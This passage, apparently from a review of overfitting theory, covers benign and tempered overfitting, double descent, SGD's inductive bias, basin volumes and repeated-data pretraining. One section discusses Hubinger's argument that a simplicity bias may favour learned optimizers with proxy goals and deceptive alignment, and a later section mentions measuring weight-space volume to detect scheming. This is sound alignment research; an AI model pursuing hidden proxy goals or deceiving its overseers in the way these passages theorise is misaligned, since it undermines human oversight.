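The term k/n is the ordinary error from estimating k weights from n examples. The term n/R is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the weak directions, and it is small only if there are many more weak directions than examples.

With 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1, and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.0001, k = 10 if b is below 100. The formula then gives 10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000 = 0.02. Up to the constant factor, fitting the noise exactly adds error equal to 2 per cent of the noise variance.

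With only 2,000 weak directions, the second term is 1,000/2,000 and the total is 0.51. Even this may be too low. If b is greater than 2, the smaller effective rank never reaches b × n, and the theorem guarantees only that the error stays above some fixed share of the noise variance. The formula of Hastie and colleagues is more definite. For the weak directions alone, noise adds s²/(g − 1) to the error, which is about 1 per cent of s² with 100,000 weak directions and all of s² with 2,000. The model with 2,000 weak directions has twice as many parameters as examples, so overparameterization alone does not make fitting noise harmless.

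*Deep learning* (2021), a survey, describes a fitted rule of this kind as the sum of a simple part, which predicts, and a spiky part, which absorbs the noise. In the example, the strong directions supply the simple part. A thousand examples are enough to estimate ten weights with most of the noise averaged out. The spiky part consists of 100,000 tiny weights. Each training example has its own pattern of values in the weak directions, nearly at right angles to all the other patterns, so the tiny weights can add up to exactly the right correction on each training example. On a new example from the same distribution, they mostly cancel out and leave an error about a tenth the size of the typical noise, though the error could be much larger on inputs from a different distribution. With 2,000 weak directions, the patterns overlap too much for this to work.

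The weak directions also absorb some of the signal. Their total variance acts much like a weight decay penalty, and the shrinkage depends on how large that total is relative to n times the variance of a strong direction. In the example, the total is 10 and n times the strong variance is 1,000, so the strong weights come out about 1 per cent too small. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, studied a simplified problem in which this shrinkage is severe. It has one strong direction with variance 100, 50,000 weak ones with variance 1, and no label noise. With 500 examples, both quantities equal 50,000, and the minimum-norm fit recovers only half of the strong weight. Its error is about 0.25, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

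Another combination of the same training inputs needs only about 15 examples to reach that error, but it must overshoot the training labels. In a certain range of sample sizes, every such combination that predicts well on new inputs fits the training data worse than a model that always outputs zero, so exact fitting can hurt prediction even when the labels contain no noise. Ranade and Sahai show that a single pass of SGD with a large step size finds combinations that predict well but fit the training data this poorly.

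Bartlett and colleagues also found that their conditions hardly ever hold for a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions. If the variance in the kth direction is proportional to k^(−α) · (ln(k + 1))^(−β), overfitting is benign only when α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Adding a little noise to the inputs, equal in every direction, can then be enough, because it creates the many weak directions that the theorem requires.

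### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

In most applications, the number of input variables stays fixed as the dataset grows. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) argue that fitting noise exactly in this setting usually does some lasting harm but doesn't ruin the model. They classify learning methods by how test error behaves as the number of training examples goes to infinity.

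| Grade | Limit of the test error | Methods that fit their data exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The lowest error possible | Some methods that average nearby labels |
| Tempered | Above the lowest possible, but finite and better than guessing | Copying the nearest neighbour's label; standard deep networks |
| Catastrophic | Infinite in regression, chance level in classification | Polynomials with as many terms as examples; regression at the double descent peak |

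Copying the label of the most similar training example is the standard case of tempered overfitting. If a random 10 per cent of labels are wrong in an otherwise easy yes-or-no problem, the copied label is wrong 10 per cent of the time, however much data there is. Measured against new labels that are just as noisy, the method's error is 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best possible rule. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) cites the classical result that, as the amount of data grows without limit, this method's error is at most twice the lowest possible. The paper also shows that benign overfitting can depend on an exact setting. A method that averages all training labels, weighted by a power of their closeness to the new input, is benign when that power exactly equals the number of input dimensions.

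Mallinar and colleagues found all three grades in kernel regression, which predicts from the training labels according to how similar the new input is to each training input. This is equivalent to linear regression with a very large or infinite number of features. If the variance of the i-th strongest direction falls as i to the power −α, with α above 1, the test error of an exact fit approaches αs², where s² is the noise variance and the lowest possible error. For the Laplace kernel, a common measure of similarity, α is (d + 1)/d for inputs with d dimensions. The test error therefore stays above the minimum by s²/d, which is 10 per cent of the noise variance in ten dimensions. For the smoother Gaussian kernel, the variances fall faster than any power and overfitting is catastrophic. Adding a fixed ridge penalty makes both kernels benign. The derivation uses non-rigorous approximations from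 statistical physics, but experiments agreed with it closely.

Deep networks trained to an exact fit also showed tempered overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues trained ResNets to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. As the data grew, the test error levelled off, at a higher level when more labels had been flipped. A three-layer network failed to overfit benignly even on a task where the correct answer was always the same. On a task with photographs of the digits 0 and 1, some of them wrongly labelled, the error came close to zero as the data grew if training was stopped early, but not if it continued to an exact fit. The datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether exact fits are benign on other tasks.

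The harm from tempered overfitting depends on how noisy the labels are. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), a set of lectures, places many practical cases between benign and harmful, but much closer to benign. When the labels are clean, there is little noise to fit, so tempered overfitting does little harm.

### How far the results reach beyond linear models

Linear theory applies to very wide neural networks scaled so that training hardly changes their weights. The output of such a "lazy" network is nearly a linear function of the changes in its weights, so gradient descent again finds a minimum-norm solution. Lavie and colleagues write that the lessons of their polynomial example carry over to lazy networks almost unchanged, but networks in practice often operate far from this limit and learn new features during training. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues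 doesn't strictly apply even to lazy networks, because it assumes the inputs are built from independent components.

Some proofs directly cover networks that do learn features. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) lists several on benign overfitting, and describes one from 2023 about two-layer networks on a task where the correct answer is always the same but some labels are flipped. Overfitting was benign when the number of input dimensions was at least of the order of n² log n, where n is the number of training examples, but only tempered with a single dimension. For 1,000 examples, n² log n is about 7 million, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

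The optimizer also matters because some optimizers favour a norm other than the sum of squares. In some settings, Adam ends at the exact fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that linear regression can overfit benignly under this norm and many others, but the conditions depend on the norm. With 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak directions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, their guarantee needs the variance of each weak direction to be far below 0.01 for the sum of squares and far below 0.0000001 for the largest weight. The variance of 0.0001 in the earlier example meets only the first condition. Overfitting could still be harmless under the largest-weight norm, because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

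Barzilai and Shamir also found that when training minimizes the sum of the absolute weights, whether overfitting is benign depends on the shape of the input distribution. Earlier work had proved it benign for suitable Gaussian inputs. But if each input takes only two values, one positive and one negative, the error from noise can grow without limit as the data increase. The solution then minimizes the largest leftover error instead of the average one, so a few extreme labels can distort it. The counterexample needs more than 2^n input dimensions, where n is the number of training examples, so it limits what theorists can prove in general but has little bearing on practice.

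Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, left out the optimizer and studied a deep network drawn at random from all weight settings that fit the training data. They assumed that some much smaller network computes the true rule. If the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the dataset, their bound on the error goes to zero for a network of fixed size. If a constant share ε of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at roughly the network's width times ε, as one would expect from tempered overfitting. The bound is loose, because with a width of 100 and 1 per cent wrong labels it allows an error rate of 100 per cent. The proof combines a small network that computes the true rule with a component that produces a narrow spike at each wrong label. Linear regression has the same split into a simple and a spiky part, but Madhow and Wang don't expect the randomly drawn network to contain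 a component that produces spikes.

*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that diffusion models can't overfit benignly in most practical settings, which is consistent with the memorization that Urfin and colleagues observed.

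## The first alignment reading in 2019: larger models as simpler models

For linear regression, theorists can say which exact fit gradient descent finds and when that fit predicts well. They had no comparable theory of deep networks in December 2019, when Evan Hubinger used double descent in an argument about the goals of future AI systems. Hubinger, the lead author of the paper on learned optimizers, made the argument in two posts on the AI Alignment Forum, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* and *Inductive biases stick around*. It has six steps:

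1. Past the interpolation threshold, many different models fit the training data exactly.
2. Training chooses between them by its inductive bias.
3. Past the threshold, larger models predict new cases better than smaller ones.
4. The inductive bias of SGD is roughly a preference for simplicity.
5. So, among models that fit the same data exactly, the larger ones are simpler.
6. So simplicity will keep shaping what AI systems learn as they grow.

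Hubinger wanted this conclusion to fill a gap in the case for learned optimizers. That case relied partly on models having limited size, because a model with few parameters has to use them efficiently, which favours compressed, general methods such as search. A very large model doesn't need to use its parameters so efficiently. But if larger models predict better because they are simpler, the pressure towards compression continues as models grow. Hubinger inferred that simplicity would favour learned optimizers and simple proxy goals, and possibly deceptive alignment, a claim Hubinger later defended at greater length.

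### Why a bias might not help at the threshold

Nakkiran and colleagues had a similar intuition about the first two steps. They suggested that effectively only one model fits the training data at the threshold, and that forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels destroys its overall structure. Larger networks have many exact fits, some of them good, and SGD finds good ones, though the researchers said they didn't yet understand why.

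Rohin Shah objected that whatever biases training toward good models acts throughout training, so it should also help at the threshold. Weight decay, for instance, penalizes large weights at every step and every model size. Hubinger replied that training mostly improves the fit, that its inductive bias only affects the choice between models that fit equally well, and that there are fewest such models to choose between at the threshold. Shah answered that an explicit penalty is part of what training minimizes, so its effect can't be limited to that choice.

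In linear regression, each of them is right about one kind of bias. Gradient descent started at zero is biased towards a small norm throughout training, but at the threshold only one setting of the weights fits the data, so this bias can't affect the final result. An explicit penalty can, because the weights no longer have to fit the data exactly, which is why it helped so much in the two-example problem. An implicit bias can therefore act throughout training and still leave a peak in test error. Hubinger pointed out that double descent occurs without explicit regularization, so the bias in question must come from the architecture and SGD.

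Shah tentatively suggested an explanation along the same lines. Each training example rules out one direction in which the weights could change without worsening the fit. When there are as many examples as parameters, no such direction is left. Extra parameters add new directions, and training can move the weights along them towards a simpler model.

Shah didn't think this could explain a second descent within a single training run, since the number of parameters stays the same. Hubinger answered that longer training can reach more models, including more that fit the training data exactly. He may be right, but nobody in the exchange measured which models training could reach. Long training is also not enough by itself, as the two smaller networks of Kubo and colleagues show.

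### Does better prediction mean a simpler model?

The third step is true only in some settings. Shah accepted that double descent sometimes happens but was not convinced that it happens in most realistic cases, so he put little trust in the odd conclusion that larger models are simpler. Another commenter noted that the peak disappears when developers stop training at the best moment, as they usually do. Hubinger agreed, but thought double descent still showed that bigger models have better inductive biases as well as more room to fit the data.

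The inference from better prediction to greater simplicity is weaker. Hubinger defended it with Occam's razor, arguing that if two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one generalizes better, that one must be simpler. If this is how we decide which model is simpler, "simpler" means little more than "better at predicting", and we can't use the argument to work out which goals are simple.

The inference can fail when simplicity is measured independently. In the linear problem with independent inputs, going from two parameters per example to ten lowered the norm of the solution but raised the error. Belkin and colleagues had been more careful. They wrote that a model predicts well when it matches the inductive bias appropriate to the problem, which leaves open the possibility that a small norm is the wrong bias for some problems.

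Larger models can also predict better because their predictions vary less from one training sample to another. Shah later came to favour this explanation, which comes from *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*. In that paper's account, bias falls steadily as a network grows, while variance rises and then falls. The error peaks if the rise in variance outweighs the fall in bias. Shah guessed that Hubinger's arguments would not work if restated in terms of bias and variance, but hadn't thought about it much.

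Averaging several models can reduce variance, and the average need not be simpler than the individual models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the random starting weights and data order. The average of three models had a lower loss on new text than they estimated for a single model of unlimited size. Storing three models takes three times as much space as storing one, so by that measure the better predictor is more complex.

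Storage may overstate complexity, however. Kim and colleagues used eight such models together to generate text, then trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model kept 83 per cent of the improvement the eight had gained by averaging, so most of that improvement fitted into a network the size of one of them. Hubinger had anticipated something like this. Trained weights contain a lot of noise, so Hubinger did not expect larger models to have lower Kolmogorov complexity, but suspected that they would have less "essential complexity" if someone could find a way to measure only that. The experiment is compatible with this suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because it doesn't show that the average is simpler than a single ordinary model.

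A commenter, Matthew Barnett, asked whether a person's concept of a dog was simpler than an image classifier's. Hubinger narrowed the claim to models that fit the same dataset exactly, noting that a human brain has learned from far more data than the classifier.

### From simple models to learned optimizers

Even if larger models are simpler in some sense, they need not be learned optimizers. The argument for optimizers relies on their having short descriptions, but gradient descent in linear regression is biased towards small weights, and a function with small weights can still take many bits to describe. John Maxwell, another commenter, added that even a bias towards compressible functions would not be enough, because learned optimizers are only some of the compressible functions and SGD may find others.

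The architecture also affects whether search has a short description. A computer program can describe a search briefly because it repeats the same few instructions many times. A simple feedforward network uses each weight only once per answer, so ten rounds of search require ten copies of the search step, and training has to produce each copy separately. Language models that write out their reasoning are less restricted, because each token they produce becomes part of the next input, which the same weights process.

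Shah thought the case for learned optimizers shouldn't depend on double descent. Humans pursue goals by searching through possible plans, yet Shah estimated that they have too few parameters, relative to their data, to be past the interpolation threshold.

### What follows from Bayes' rule

Hubinger also sketched a Bayesian version of double descent. Suppose training selects the hypothesis with the highest probability given the data, from an ever larger class of hypotheses. At first the selected hypothesis improves by fitting the data better. Once some hypotheses fit perfectly, any further improvement comes from a higher prior probability.

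Shah replied that a Bayesian learner weighs the prior from the start and might never select a perfect fit, because the prior can rule out hypotheses that merely memorize. In Hubinger's example, a second descent would occur because the class didn't contain the best hypothesis at first. Hubinger agreed and suggested that actual training may give the prior too little weight compared with the fit.

One part of Hubinger's argument needs none of this. Let A and B be two hypotheses and D the training data. Bayes' rule gives

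P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

The left side is the odds after seeing the data, and the first ratio on the right is the prior odds. For independent examples x₁ to xₙ, the last ratio is a product with one factor per example:

P(D | A) / P(D | B) = [P(x₁ | A) / P(x₁ | B)] × … × [P(xₙ | A) / P(xₙ | B)].

If A and B give every example the same probability, as the coin and wall hypotheses do, the product is 1, so the odds after any amount of data equal the prior odds.

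The number of examples that distinguish the hypotheses therefore matters more than the size of the dataset. Suppose the prior favours a proxy goal over the intended one by 1,000 to 1, and each distinguishing example is twice as probable under the intended goal. Ten such examples bring the odds to about even, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If one example in 10,000 distinguishes the goals, the dataset needs about 100,000 examples to include ten that do.

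SGD does not calculate these probabilities, but a similar point holds for it. If two models behave identically on every training input, they have the same training error, so the error can't explain why training produced one rather than the other. This is true whether or not the models fit their data exactly, and whether or not there is a second descent. Shah's expectation that powerful systems will have too much data to interpolate therefore doesn't make inductive bias irrelevant to their goals. But we can't tell from Bayes' rule which goal the prior favours, and without the link between size and simplicity, we can't tell from double descent either.

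### Pretraining on more text than a model can memorize

Shah's expectation was about whether future systems would be past the interpolation threshold. Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token of a large collection of text. Developers have traditionally used each passage about once.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a language model can store. They trained small transformers on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and calculated how many fewer bits were needed to describe the strings using the trained model. As they added more strings, the total saving levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

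They then varied the size of the dataset and found double descent. The loss on new data got worse as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity, and fell quickly once the training set exceeded it. They suggest this happens because a model with no room left to memorize examples one by one has to use what the examples have in common.

By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention one such model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, that text would be nearly 200 times what the model can store. Shah was right about such models, which are far from the threshold, on the side where there is too much data to fit exactly. They can still memorize passages that occur many times.

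### Repeated data and heavy weight decay

Developers are running short of new text. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent, while the computing power used for pretraining grows fourfold. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), training on the same data several times is already widespread. This repetition moves models back towards the interpolation threshold.

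Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million tokens, an extreme case. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, too many passes through the data increased the loss on new text while the training loss kept falling. Making the model larger didn't solve this problem, since the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model even when each was trained for its best number of passes.

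Kim and colleagues then tuned the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes over the data together for each model. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, towards an estimated limit of 3.43, compared with about 3.75 for the best result without the extra regularization. They connect this with the theory of overparameterized regression, in which the best penalty removes the double descent peak.

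The larger models needed a stronger push towards small weights, whereas one might expect them to need a weaker one if models became simpler just by growing. Hubinger's claim concerns exact fits, and the comparison doesn't test it directly because Kim and colleagues chose the number of passes that gave the lowest loss on new text. Their largest model also had fewer layers than the next largest, which may have made its overfitting worse. Still, the result supports a weaker version of the sixth step. A preference for small weights became more important as models grew relative to their data, but the developers had to supply much of it.

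Later work found the same need for regularization. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens, and strong weight decay reduced its loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They found that a shortage of distinct text harmed larger models more, even with strong weight decay. They improved the models further by also training them on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorized details. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* found, across hundreds of models, that larger ones overfit repeated data faster and that strong weight decay reduced overfitting by about 70 per cent.

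The optimizer can supply part of the regularization. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on a billion tokens and varied the batch size of its SGD-style updates. Batches of 64 sequences gave a loss of 2.977 on new text, compared with 3.124 for batches of 512, a more typical size. The larger batches eventually fitted the training data better, so a poor fit doesn't explain their higher loss on new text. Min thinks the likely reason is that small batches give noisier updates, and that the noise acts as implicit regularization. With batches of 64, the model needed no more weight decay for 20 passes than for one. Kim and colleagues also used batches of 64 and did need heavy weight decay, but they had a fifth as much text.

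### Fine-tuning to an exact fit

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, and models sometimes fit these examples exactly. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions for 51,200 updates in each run. One pass through 51,200 solutions led to an average accuracy of 17 per cent on hard mathematics and science questions, while thirty-two passes through 1,600 solutions led to 39 per cent. After the thirty-two passes, the model's top prediction was correct for essentially every token in the training solutions.

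Benign overfitting doesn't fully describe this result, because the loss on held-out solutions rose even as accuracy on the questions improved. Accuracy improved partly because the models finished more of their answers: 24 per cent after one pass, compared with 89 per cent after 32. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the full explanation open. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, did best with eight passes, when it scored 29 per cent, and fell to 12 per cent with 128 passes through 400 solutions, so fitting very few examples exactly can also do harm.

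A model with 7 billion parameters can fit 1,600 solutions in a vast number of ways, and how it behaves on other inputs depends on the inductive bias of fine-tuning. That bias depends partly on the starting weights, as it does for gradient descent in linear regression. In fine-tuning, those weights already encode a great deal, so the result may depend more on pretraining than on any general preference for simplicity.

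### Reinforcement learning on problems the model has solved

Reinforcement learning can have a larger effect with even less data. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers to a single mathematics problem. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 other problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, the same as after training on 1,209 problems.

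Another of their problems was labeled with a slightly wrong answer, 12.8 instead of about 12.7. Within 100 steps, the model had learned to give that wrong answer almost every time, but its average test accuracy rose by another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. Near the end, its reasoning on the training problem had turned into multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, while its answers to test problems remained readable.

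Much of this improvement, which looks like a second descent, has a more ordinary explanation. The model could already do most of the mathematics, and some of the gain came from learning to present answers in the required format. Rewarding it only for varied output, not for correct answers, raised its MATH500 score by 27 points. When Wang and colleagues used all 1,209 problems, training accuracy was still rising after 2,000 steps, but test accuracy improved little after about 1,000. They therefore have no evidence that improvement after a perfect training score is normal in larger runs.

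Repetition is useful in larger runs too. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) varied how often examples were repeated while keeping the total number of training examples fixed, and found that performance depended mainly on the total rather than on how many examples were distinct.

As a model improves, it solves more of its training problems on every attempt. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) counted 443 newly solved problems in the first 80 steps of one run. Many current methods train a model by comparing the rewards of several answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem once every answer earns full reward. The paper adds wrong answers for comparison, and accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 22 to 33 per cent during the run. The added answers help the model distinguish right from wrong solutions, but they don't distinguish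 between two goals that would both lead it to give the right one.

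## Which solutions training finds: the roles of architecture and optimizer

When models fit the training data equally well, training error doesn't determine which one training finds. The architecture might affect the result, if most settings of a network's weights give one kind of model. The optimizer, which determines the route from the starting weights to a fit, and the starting weights themselves might also affect it. Researchers have tried to separate these influences, mostly in small image classifiers, but they still disagree about how much the optimizer contributes.

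### Bad fits next to good ones

Training can find exact fits that predict badly, so a lack of such fits cannot explain why networks predict well. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* by adding a second term to the usual training objective, which favours wrong answers on extra images from outside the training set. A large enough network can satisfy both terms at once. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary ResNet18 classified 97.1 per cent of the test images correctly, while one trained with the extra term classified only 28.2 per cent correctly. The two networks had the same architecture, starting weights and settings, and both fitted the whole training set.

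In a smaller problem, with points arranged in a spiral, Huang and colleagues followed an ordinary training run and searched for solutions that generalize badly, starting from the run's position after every tenth epoch. They found some close to each position, with test accuracy below 53 per cent, where guessing gives 50. The ordinary run bypassed them all and ended at 98.5 per cent. The experiment later came up in the debate about scheming as evidence against arguments that merely count solutions.

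Huang and colleagues think training misses the solutions that fit the training data but generalize poorly because those solutions occupy so little of the space of possible weights. They define the basin of a solution as the region around it where the training loss stays below 0.1. If r is the distance from the solution to the edge of the basin in a random direction, and n is the number of weights, the volume of the basin is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. When n is large, small differences in width become enormous differences in volume. In a network with 269,722 weights, the size of one they trained, a basin 1 per cent wider in every direction has about 10^1,166 times the volume.

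They also trained one type of network with 13 different optimizers, and every version predicted far better than a linear model about the size of their networks. They concluded that the shape of the loss function matters more than the choice of optimizer.

### From weights to functions

The architecture can favour some functions before training begins. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez et al., 2018) defines the parameter-function map as the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings lead to the same function. In a common type of network, for example, doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves the function unchanged. Some functions therefore come up much more often than others when the weights are random, and these tend to be simple.

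Choosing a machine's settings at random can favor simple functions even if nobody builds in a preference for simplicity. Suppose that 100 random bits determine what an idealized machine does. One function requires particular values for the first 20 bits, and the other 80 bits then have no effect. Another function requires particular values for all 100. The first has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and the second has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the simpler function is about 10²⁴ times as likely.

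The theory behind this comparison predicts that if a simple map is biased, the probability of a function falls roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. It doesn't prove that any particular map is biased, and the evidence that neural networks behave this way comes largely from experiments. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and co-workers, 2025) found this exponential pattern with suitable measures of complexity. When Mingard and co-workers pushed networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which small changes to an input can greatly change the output, the bias towards simple functions weakened and the networks predicted worse. The bias therefore depends on the network's setup, and it seems to contribute to good prediction.

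### Gradient descent compared with Bayesian sampling

Random networks are untrained, and training could override their preferences. To find out, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with a Bayesian learner whose prior is the probability P(f) that random weights give the function f. If the labels contain no noise, this learner discards every function that gets a training example wrong and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

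P(f | training data) = P(f) / P(training data).

Suppose we draw random weights repeatedly until they fit the data. If SGD reaches each function with the same probability as this procedure, it adds no inductive bias of its own.

Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 images. They identified each function by how it classified 100 test images, which allows 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different functions. They then trained the network a million times from new random weights, stopped each run once it fitted the training set, and counted how often each function appeared. Finding a fit to 10,000 images by drawing weights at random is infeasible, so they estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process, a method that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

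The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the probability for both SGD and the Bayesian learner. If all the functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The two learners' probabilities for a given function usually agreed to within a factor of ten. Average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Bayesian learner. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, for film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. For the digits, the agreement became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

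This is good evidence that the architecture accounts for much of the inductive bias in these networks, but the comparison has gaps. Sampling finds only the more likely functions, so Mingard and colleagues could only conjecture how rarely SGD would reach the ones that generalize worst. Pakman and colleagues object that the infinite-width approximation doesn't apply directly to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues also say the match holds "to first order", with smaller differences that depend on the optimizer, batch size and learning rate.

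The definition of a function is a more serious limitation for arguments about goals. Two networks that agree on 100 ordinary test images count as the same function, even if they behave differently on unusual images. In CoinRun, if every test level had the coin by the wall, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the wall would count as the same function.

### Guessing the weights

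The volume hypothesis is that well-generalizing solutions fill far more of parameter space than badly generalizing ones, so training tends to find them. If this is true, an optimizer that doesn't use gradients should also find good solutions. Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested such an optimizer in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. It draws every weight at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and starts again if it doesn't.

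Guessing works only for tiny datasets. A function that answered at random would fit 16 two-class examples once in 65,536 tries and 32 examples once in about 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues used between 2 and 32 images and a network with more than 10,000 weights. The network could fit the training images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. The guessed networks did about as well on test images as networks trained with SGD, but only when the researchers rescaled the weights and compared networks with similar training loss. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge in the slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

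*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced even the partial agreement between SGD and guessing to poor starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights this large produce large outputs, so as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, its loss is close to zero, the gradients become tiny, and SGD practically stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from 16 examples. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8. With standard, smaller starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3 per cent. Guessing didn't improve, because rescaling a layer of such a network doesn't change its classifications.

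In these experiments, the solutions that SGD found were much better than typical exact fits, so they must have filled a small share of the available volume. Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Wider networks predicted better when SGD trained them but not when the weights were guessed, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from the optimizer. Deeper networks did worse with both methods, which suggests an effect of the architecture.

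Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion with larger datasets. They used methods from physics to estimate how much of parameter space has a given combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the typical network generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD. The published version (2026) adds that the advantage is larger in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues note that in one example the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

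### Dataset size as a possible explanation

Pakman and colleagues suspected that these results differed because the datasets did. They studied networks of about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to 1 or −1, with 30, 300 or 600 training images in ten classes. They wanted to know how many settings of the weights produce each combination of training and test accuracy. There are too many settings to count directly, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and is weighted towards combinations it has seldom reached. The weighting needed to make the walk reach every combination equally often indicates how many settings produce each one. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

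The table shows the results for their basic architecture. A "typical fit" has the most common test accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training data exactly.

| Training images | Digits, typical fit | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, typical fit | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

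The advantage of gradient descent over a typical fit shrank from 30 to 13.5 points on digits and from 27 to 9 points on clothing. It also shrank in most of the other comparisons, but in a deeper network on digits it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. Dataset size is therefore a plausible explanation for the conflict. However, gradient descent still had an advantage at 600 images, so the claim that more data would eliminate it is an extrapolation. Ordinary networks, whose weights are not limited to two values, may also behave differently.

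Pakman and colleagues also argue that the bias towards simple functions is a more basic explanation than volume. Whether a solution generalizes well depends on the new cases it will face, so nobody can say from the training set alone which solutions should have the larger volume. If a random guess has probability p of giving the true function, guessing stops after about 1/p tries on average, as though the learner had chosen from a list of that length. The classical bound for a finite class therefore applies roughly, but it is useless if the true function is complex, because p is then tiny.

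### The volume around one network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures the region around a single trained network where its predictions stay almost the same, instead of sampling the whole space. The region's "local volume" is the probability that random starting weights would fall inside it. The estimate for Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, is 1 in 10^360,000,000. Picking out a region that small takes about 1.2 billion bits, or roughly 39 per weight. The true volume could be much larger, because the method tends to underestimate it.

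Scherlis and Belrose repeated the bad-solution experiment with a network of 3.4 million weights. The network that generalized badly ended with a smaller local volume than the ordinary one, even when they measured it on training images that both networks handled alike. They hope that such measurements might eventually help detect scheming or other hidden behaviour. But for about the first 30,000 training steps, the bad network had the larger volume, so a small volume is not a reliable warning sign throughout training.

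*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) found that solutions that generalize well can have small volumes too. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST digits also fits any small subset of them. Fan and colleagues compared it with a network trained only on such a subset, measuring both basins with the subset's training loss. The network trained on all the digits predicted new digits far better, but its basin was much smaller. Training on the subset alone never finds such a solution. Adding data shrinks both basins, but it shrinks the subset-trained network's basin faster, until the better solution has the larger basin.

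Volume may therefore explain why training avoids the deliberately bad solutions, but this doesn't imply that training finds the best one. Volume favours the solutions that take up the most space given the current data. There were exceptions to this pattern. In the spiral problem and in modular arithmetic, the solutions that training found sometimes had smaller basins than solutions from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that a kind of solution can still be the most likely if it has many small basins instead of a few large ones.

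### Singular learning theory

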